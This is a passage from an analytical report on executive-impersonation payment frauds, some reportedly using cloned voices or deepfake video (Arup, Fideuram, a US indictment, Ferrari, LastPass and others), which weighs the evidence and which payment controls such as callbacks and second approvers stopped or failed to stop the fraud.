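Hindsight also biases these records. Gibson Dunn (2018), a law firm that defends companies, complains that SEC staff often treat a control as inadequate simply because it didn't prevent the misconduct. The firm has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection is sound, because even a very good control will occasionally let a fraud through, and investigators examine the case where it did.

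Successful checks sometimes appear in the background of a case about someone else's loss. Bile's lawyer stopped the first attempt on the settlement with one phone call. Two days after Don Hinds finished paying for its Explorers, another dealer, Bill Estes Ford, received false instructions for six more cars worth about $220,000. Its staff became suspicious and contacted Beau Townsend, whose sales manager said he hadn't sent them. The Estes deal produced no lawsuit of its own, so the only description of that check here is a few lines in the Don Hinds ruling.

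## Cases in which criminals used synthetic voices or video

The criminals who defrauded Apache and Mississippi Silicon used only email, forged letters and ordinary phone calls. In a smaller group of cases, police, prosecutors or victims say that criminals also imitated a particular person's voice or face. These cases suggest which controls still work once an employee believes they have heard or seen the boss. Most public accounts omit details that would help other companies, such as who else approved the payment.

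### Arup's video meeting

The engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in early 2024. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, reports that an employee in the Hong Kong office was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside after joining a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers.

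In the Arup case, everyone on the video call except the employee was fake, according to Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police. He said the criminals had taken video and audio of the executives from YouTube. The news site HKFP reported that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the employee. People often cite the case as proof that criminals can hold a live conversation behind false faces, which this account does not support.

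Almost any question would therefore have exposed the fraud, but the employee may not have expected to speak in a meeting where senior colleagues were giving instructions. Companies can no longer count on a question exposing a fake, because software can now swap faces during a live call.

The fraud ended when the employee checked with Arup's head office in Britain, about a week after the criminals first made contact. This check was in effect a callback, and it worked even though the employee had found the meeting convincing. The same call before the first transfer would have prevented the whole loss.

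It is not clear from public accounts whether Arup required a callback or a second approver. The 15 transfers averaged about $1.7 million each, so either one person could send that much alone or a second approval failed to stop the payments. Arup told Prakash that the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems, which is believable because an authorized employee made the payments.

A one-week hold on payments to new accounts might also have helped Arup, because the employee's call to Britain could then have come in time to cancel most of the transfers.

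### Fideuram's chairman and the lawyer he knew

Two years later, criminals took more than four times as much from Fideuram, an Italian private bank that belongs to the Intesa Sanpaolo group. The newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story in September 2026. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) summarizes the newspaper's reconstruction of what happened that February:

1. Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo. The message asked for urgent transfers for an international deal and mentioned technical problems that kept Intesa from making them itself.
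2. Someone phoned Molesini, claiming to be Paolo Nastasi, who runs the Italian office of the law firm A&O Shearman. Molesini knew Nastasi personally, and the voice sounded like his.
3. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm named the companies and accounts to pay.
4. Molesini asked Fideuram's finance chief to make the transfers, which came to €95 million.

The criminals imitated Messina, the parent company's chief executive, only in writing. They used the cloned voice for the lawyer, who confirmed what Messina had supposedly written. Molesini didn't have to call anyone, because the confirmation came to him. As chairman of a subsidiary, he presumably had a number for Messina, and calling it would very likely have exposed the fraud. A call from the finance chief to Molesini would not have exposed it, because Molesini was making the request himself and believed it was genuine.

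Molesini accepted the voice as that of a man he knew. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the experiments in which knowing the speaker did little to protect listeners. The size of the request didn't reveal the fraud either. Il Post describes a sum close to €100 million as normal for this kind of deal, at a bank that manages €450 billion.

Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, according to Reuters. None of the reports explains what the irregularities were or who noticed them. This is the most useful missing detail in the case, because the check that caught the transfers might have prevented them if it had been done before the money left.

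Reports also differ on how much money the bank recovered. Reuters gives about €53 million recovered and €36 million missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) gives €59 million recovered, which adds up to €95 million with the €36 million missing. It also reports that a court order in May froze €13 million in Portugal, and that Fideuram had already blocked more than €40 million in China. Adding €13 million and €40 million gives Reuters' figure, so its sources may have rounded down the Chinese amount.

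Milan prosecutors are investigating one suspect, whom il Giornale describes as a 48-year-old Israeli citizen. Molesini isn't under investigation. He resigned in March, citing personal reasons. Fideuram and Intesa declined to comment to Reuters, so the public account relies on unnamed sources and newspaper reconstructions.

### Two more Italian banks

Milan prosecutors are investigating frauds against two other banks, which il Giornale doesn't name. In May 2026, a manager at one of them allegedly authorized about €24 million in transfers. The money passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain, and investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona. The other bank is smaller and lost about €2 million, some of which turned up in Croatia.

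Both investigations concern cloned voices, but il Giornale doesn't say whose voices the criminals imitated or what checks the banks made. So far, prosecutors haven't linked the two frauds to each other or to Fideuram.

At two of the three banks, the criminals deceived someone with the authority to start very large transfers. The rules for accounts staff may not have covered these people, which could explain why the banks fell for a kind of fraud that banks publish so much advice on avoiding.

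Reuters also mentions the businessman Massimo Moratti, who sent nearly €1 million abroad in 2025 after criminals imitated the voice of an Italian minister. He later got the money back. His case is weak evidence about company controls, since a private individual may have no accounts department to check a payment requested by phone.

### The false lawyers in the American indictment

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police had arrested the three men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests are pending, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The alleged fraud ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and took more than $129 million, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to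 impersonate corporate execs* (2026).

No court has tested these allegations. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and it was unclear whether Hazan had a lawyer (*3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026).

*3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence* (McClallen, 2026) reports the method that prosecutors describe. Members of the group contacted an employee in the name of the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. On calls, they imitated the chief executive's voice, face or both. The false chief executive then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a large international firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. The group also played the lawyer, who told the employee where to send the money.

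This gives a cautious employee someone to call for confirmation. The employee contacts what seems to be a well-known law firm and reaches a professional who knows all about the deal. The call differs from a callback only in that the criminals supplied the contact details. Apache's employee made the same mistake by using contact details from a forged letterhead. In the American case, the criminals allegedly told the employee to get in touch, so the company's advice to confirm by phone could have helped the criminals.

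Adding a lawyer also makes the imitation easier, because an employee may know the chief executive's voice but has probably never heard the lawyer's. Prosecutors say the group used its technology to impersonate lawyers as well as executives, but a confident person with a suitable accent might have impersonated the lawyers just as well without it.

If the employee finds the law firm's number independently and calls it, the real lawyer may refuse to discuss a client's deal but can still say they sent no payment instructions. Asking the company's own legal department may be quicker, since it should know which outside firms the company uses. Calling the chief executive on a stored number would also work, because in this scheme nobody had deceived the real chief executive.

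The method closely resembles the one used at Fideuram, where a false chief executive also sent a message and a false lawyer phoned. *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) lists Portugal and China among the countries where the American victims' money went, and some of Fideuram's money went to both. But none of the reports connects the two cases, and none of the three defendants is 48. The method was also publicly known, since the Singapore authorities' advisory had described false executives backed up by a false lawyer in March 2025, nearly a year before Fideuram paid.

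### A script for keeping the employee quiet

Prosecutors say Soall mainly played British lawyers and had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the script was meant to convince employees not to discuss the deal with colleagues.

Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, describes an answer the criminals had prepared. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed a nondisclosure agreement, the lawyer would reply that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. The question is a sensible way for an employee to find out which colleagues already know and can be consulted. The answer is clever because it makes the employee's doubt seem normal while leaving them nobody to ask.

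The nondisclosure agreement makes the secrecy look official. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the group sometimes sent messages through electronic signature services such as DocuSign. An employee who has learned to check the sender's address might find nothing wrong, because a real company delivered the message.

A demand for secrecy is a better warning sign than an odd voice. Criminals can improve the voice, but if they drop the secrecy, the employee may mention the fake deal to someone who knows it doesn't exist. Real acquisitions are secret too, so employees need a named person in finance or legal whom they are allowed to tell about any deal.

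### The payment that another department stopped

The indictment also describes a failed attempt. On October 8, 2024, an employee at a New York investment firm received an email about a deal, sent in the chief executive's name. It included a nondisclosure agreement and the name of a lawyer to call that day. The employee authorized a transfer of $2.85 million. The firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment, according to Edelson.

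Neither Edelson nor Brinsa explains what the operations staff noticed. The staff might have called the chief executive, asked why the firm was paying an unfamiliar company, or found that a document was missing. Probably nobody had invited them to a call with the false chief executive or asked them to sign anything, so they could look at the payment without having heard the fraudsters' story.

An advantage of requiring a second person in the payment process is that it doesn't rely on the employee to ask for help. The criminals' script was designed to stop the employee from talking to colleagues, but the criminals couldn't keep the payment from reaching those colleagues.

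This is the best evidence among these cases that a second person can stop such a fraud, but it is a single success. Prosecutors also list six companies that paid:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
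| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

Second approvals probably failed at some of these companies, though this isn't stated in the reports. A bank and a mutual fund company are unlikely to let one person send millions alone.

Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies, so we can roughly estimate how often it succeeded. The six listed losses total $31.9 million, or about $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, a total of $129 million implies about 24 victims, or about 1% of 2,000 companies. If the unlisted victims lost only $1 million each, there would be about 103 victims, or 5% of 2,000. Both percentages would be lower if the group targeted more than 2,000 companies, and "thousands" could mean many more.

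So the vast majority of the targeted companies probably didn't pay. Nobody knows how much callbacks, second approvers or training helped, since many employees may have deleted the first email without ever speaking to a fake chief executive.

### Ferrari, WPP and LastPass

In July 2024, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number about a confidential acquisition. The sender posed as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A caller then imitated Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. According to Bloomberg, the executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, at which point the caller hung up.

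The executive asked about the book after noticing a flaw in the voice, and might not have asked if the clone had been better. A routine callback would not have depended on the executive noticing a flaw.

Prakash also names the advertising group WPP as a target. The Guardian reported in May 2024 that criminals had opened a WhatsApp account with a photograph of WPP's chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of a WPP agency. They played a cloned voice and YouTube footage of another executive, while someone posing as Read typed in the meeting chat. WPP credited its staff's vigilance with stopping the fraud but didn't explain what had made them suspicious, so other companies can't learn much from the case.

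An employee of the password manager company LastPass received WhatsApp calls, texts and at least one voicemail from someone posing as the chief executive, Karim Toubba. The voicemail imitated Toubba's voice. LastPass said in April 2024 that the employee had ignored and reported the messages because WhatsApp wasn't a normal channel for company business and the messages pressed for urgent action.

The LastPass employee didn't have to judge the voice, because the request came through WhatsApp, which was the wrong channel. A rule against acting on such requests would also have helped at Fideuram, Ferrari and WPP, where the criminals used WhatsApp too. Most organizations in the AFP survey said they ban payments that start from emails or similar messages, but such a ban protects a company only if it also covers messages between senior executives, who may be used to running the business by phone.

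### A second request in Singapore

In March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, then joined a Zoom call with supposed senior executives. The director sent about $499,000. When the criminals asked for another $1.4 million, the director became suspicious and sought help. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money.

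The second, larger request exposed the fraud, but companies can't count on criminals making one. If the criminals had stopped at $499,000, they might have kept it. The director's quick report helped recover the money, and the insurers' recovery figures show that quick reporting often helps. Arup's employee, by contrast, made 15 transfers before anyone called the police.

### The cases by control

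The table groups the cases by the control that decided the result or might have changed it. It includes the case of the customer of the insurer Resilience whose loss began with cloned voices on an audio-only Teams call.

| Control | Case | What happened | Who says criminals used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the real person or office | Arup, 2024 | Employee called after 15 transfers; HK$200 million lost | Police and Arup |
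| Call to the real person or office | Fideuram, 2026 | No such call reported before payment; €95 million sent, about €36 million missing | Unnamed sources |
| Call to the real person or office | Resilience customer | A callback would probably have exposed the fraud; money recovered | Insurer |
| Call using the criminals' contact details | Victims in the US indictment, 2024–2026 | Employees contacted false lawyers; over $129 million allegedly stolen | Prosecutors |
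| Review by another department | New York investment firm, 2024 | Operations staff stopped a $2.85 million payment | Prosecutors, about the scheme as a whole |
| Question about a shared memory | Ferrari, 2024 | Caller hung up; nothing paid | Press report |
| Refusal to use an unusual channel | LastPass, 2024 | Employee ignored and reported the messages | LastPass |
| Staff vigilance, details not public | WPP, 2024 | Nothing paid | WPP |
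| Quick report to the bank and police | Singapore finance director, 2025 | About $499,000 sent and recovered | Police |
| Not known | Two other Italian banks, 2026 | About €24 million and €2 million sent; part recovered | Press report on the investigations |
| Not known | Massimo Moratti, 2025 | Nearly €1 million sent and recovered | Press report |

In these cases, no one who called the supposed requester on an independently held number before paying lost the money. That is encouraging, but the cases don't establish how often such calls prevent fraud, because few of the reports state which checks the victims made, and a company that followed its procedure and still lost millions might not want to publicize it.

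### Which cases become public

A theft of €95 million makes the news even if the bank says nothing, but companies that foil an attempt can usually choose whether to disclose it. LastPass, which sells security software, had a commercial reason to publicize that its staff had foiled one.

Reporters also prefer interesting stories, and an executive who catches an impostor with a question about a book makes a better story than a clerk who dials a number from a list. Published cases therefore probably make quick thinking look more important than it is, and routine callbacks less important.

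The cases are also less independent than they seem from the number of reports. Much of the American coverage is based on one indictment and one press release, and the Italian reports on Fideuram trace back to one newspaper. If the prosecutors are right, the same group used one method against the six listed victims and the New York firm, so these cases provide little evidence of how other criminals work.

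Details also change as people retell a case. Il Post compares the Fideuram case with a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong that cost "an important financial institution" $25 million after a fake video conference. The victim was almost certainly Arup, an engineering firm. This mistake is harmless, but a similar one about who approved a payment, or who phoned whom, could lead a company to choose the wrong control.

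In most of these cases, the criminal posed as an executive with an urgent or secret deal. None of the reports describes a criminal cloning the voice of a supplier's familiar account manager to change bank details, although this seems quite feasible. Such frauds may be rare because email works well enough. They may also be too small to attract reporters, or victims may assume they spoke to an impostor who wasn't using AI.

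### How strong the evidence of AI is

The Arup case has the best evidence that criminals used synthetic voices and video. Both the police and the company said the voices and images were fake, and the police explained where the source material came from.

In the Fideuram case, unnamed sources said that criminals cloned the lawyer's voice. None of the reports mentions a recording of the call or a forensic analysis. If nobody recorded the call, investigators may have little evidence beyond the chairman's memory that the voice sounded right. Cloning is plausible, since Il Post notes that criminals can build a clone from interviews and conference recordings, but a good human mimic could also have fooled the chairman over the phone.

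The alleged fraud in the American case required nothing more than tools for copying voices and faces, which criminals have had for years, although the Justice Department calls the technology "super intelligence". Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the press release doesn't name any tools or explain how the imitation worked. The public currently knows less about the software than about the handwritten script, though evidence may emerge at a trial.

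The evidence that criminals used a cloned voice is weaker still for the failed attempt in New York. Edelson and Brinsa describe an email and a false lawyer, but don't say whether the employee heard an imitation of the chief executive. The case is good evidence for having a second department review payments, but we can learn little from it about how employees respond to cloned voices.

Almost everyone involved has a reason to emphasize AI. Victims may be less embarrassed to have fallen for a perfect imitation than for a WhatsApp message, prosecutors want to show that they are keeping up with new crimes, and security firms want to sell their products.

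A callback exposes a human mimic as well as it exposes a cloned voice, so whether the voices were synthetic matters mainly for estimating how much extra harm cloning does. Molesini had already received a plausible message apparently from his parent company's chief executive, and the emails with the account details looked genuine. He might have paid even if the lawyer on the phone had been a stranger, as the doctor was to the nurses in Hofling's experiment.
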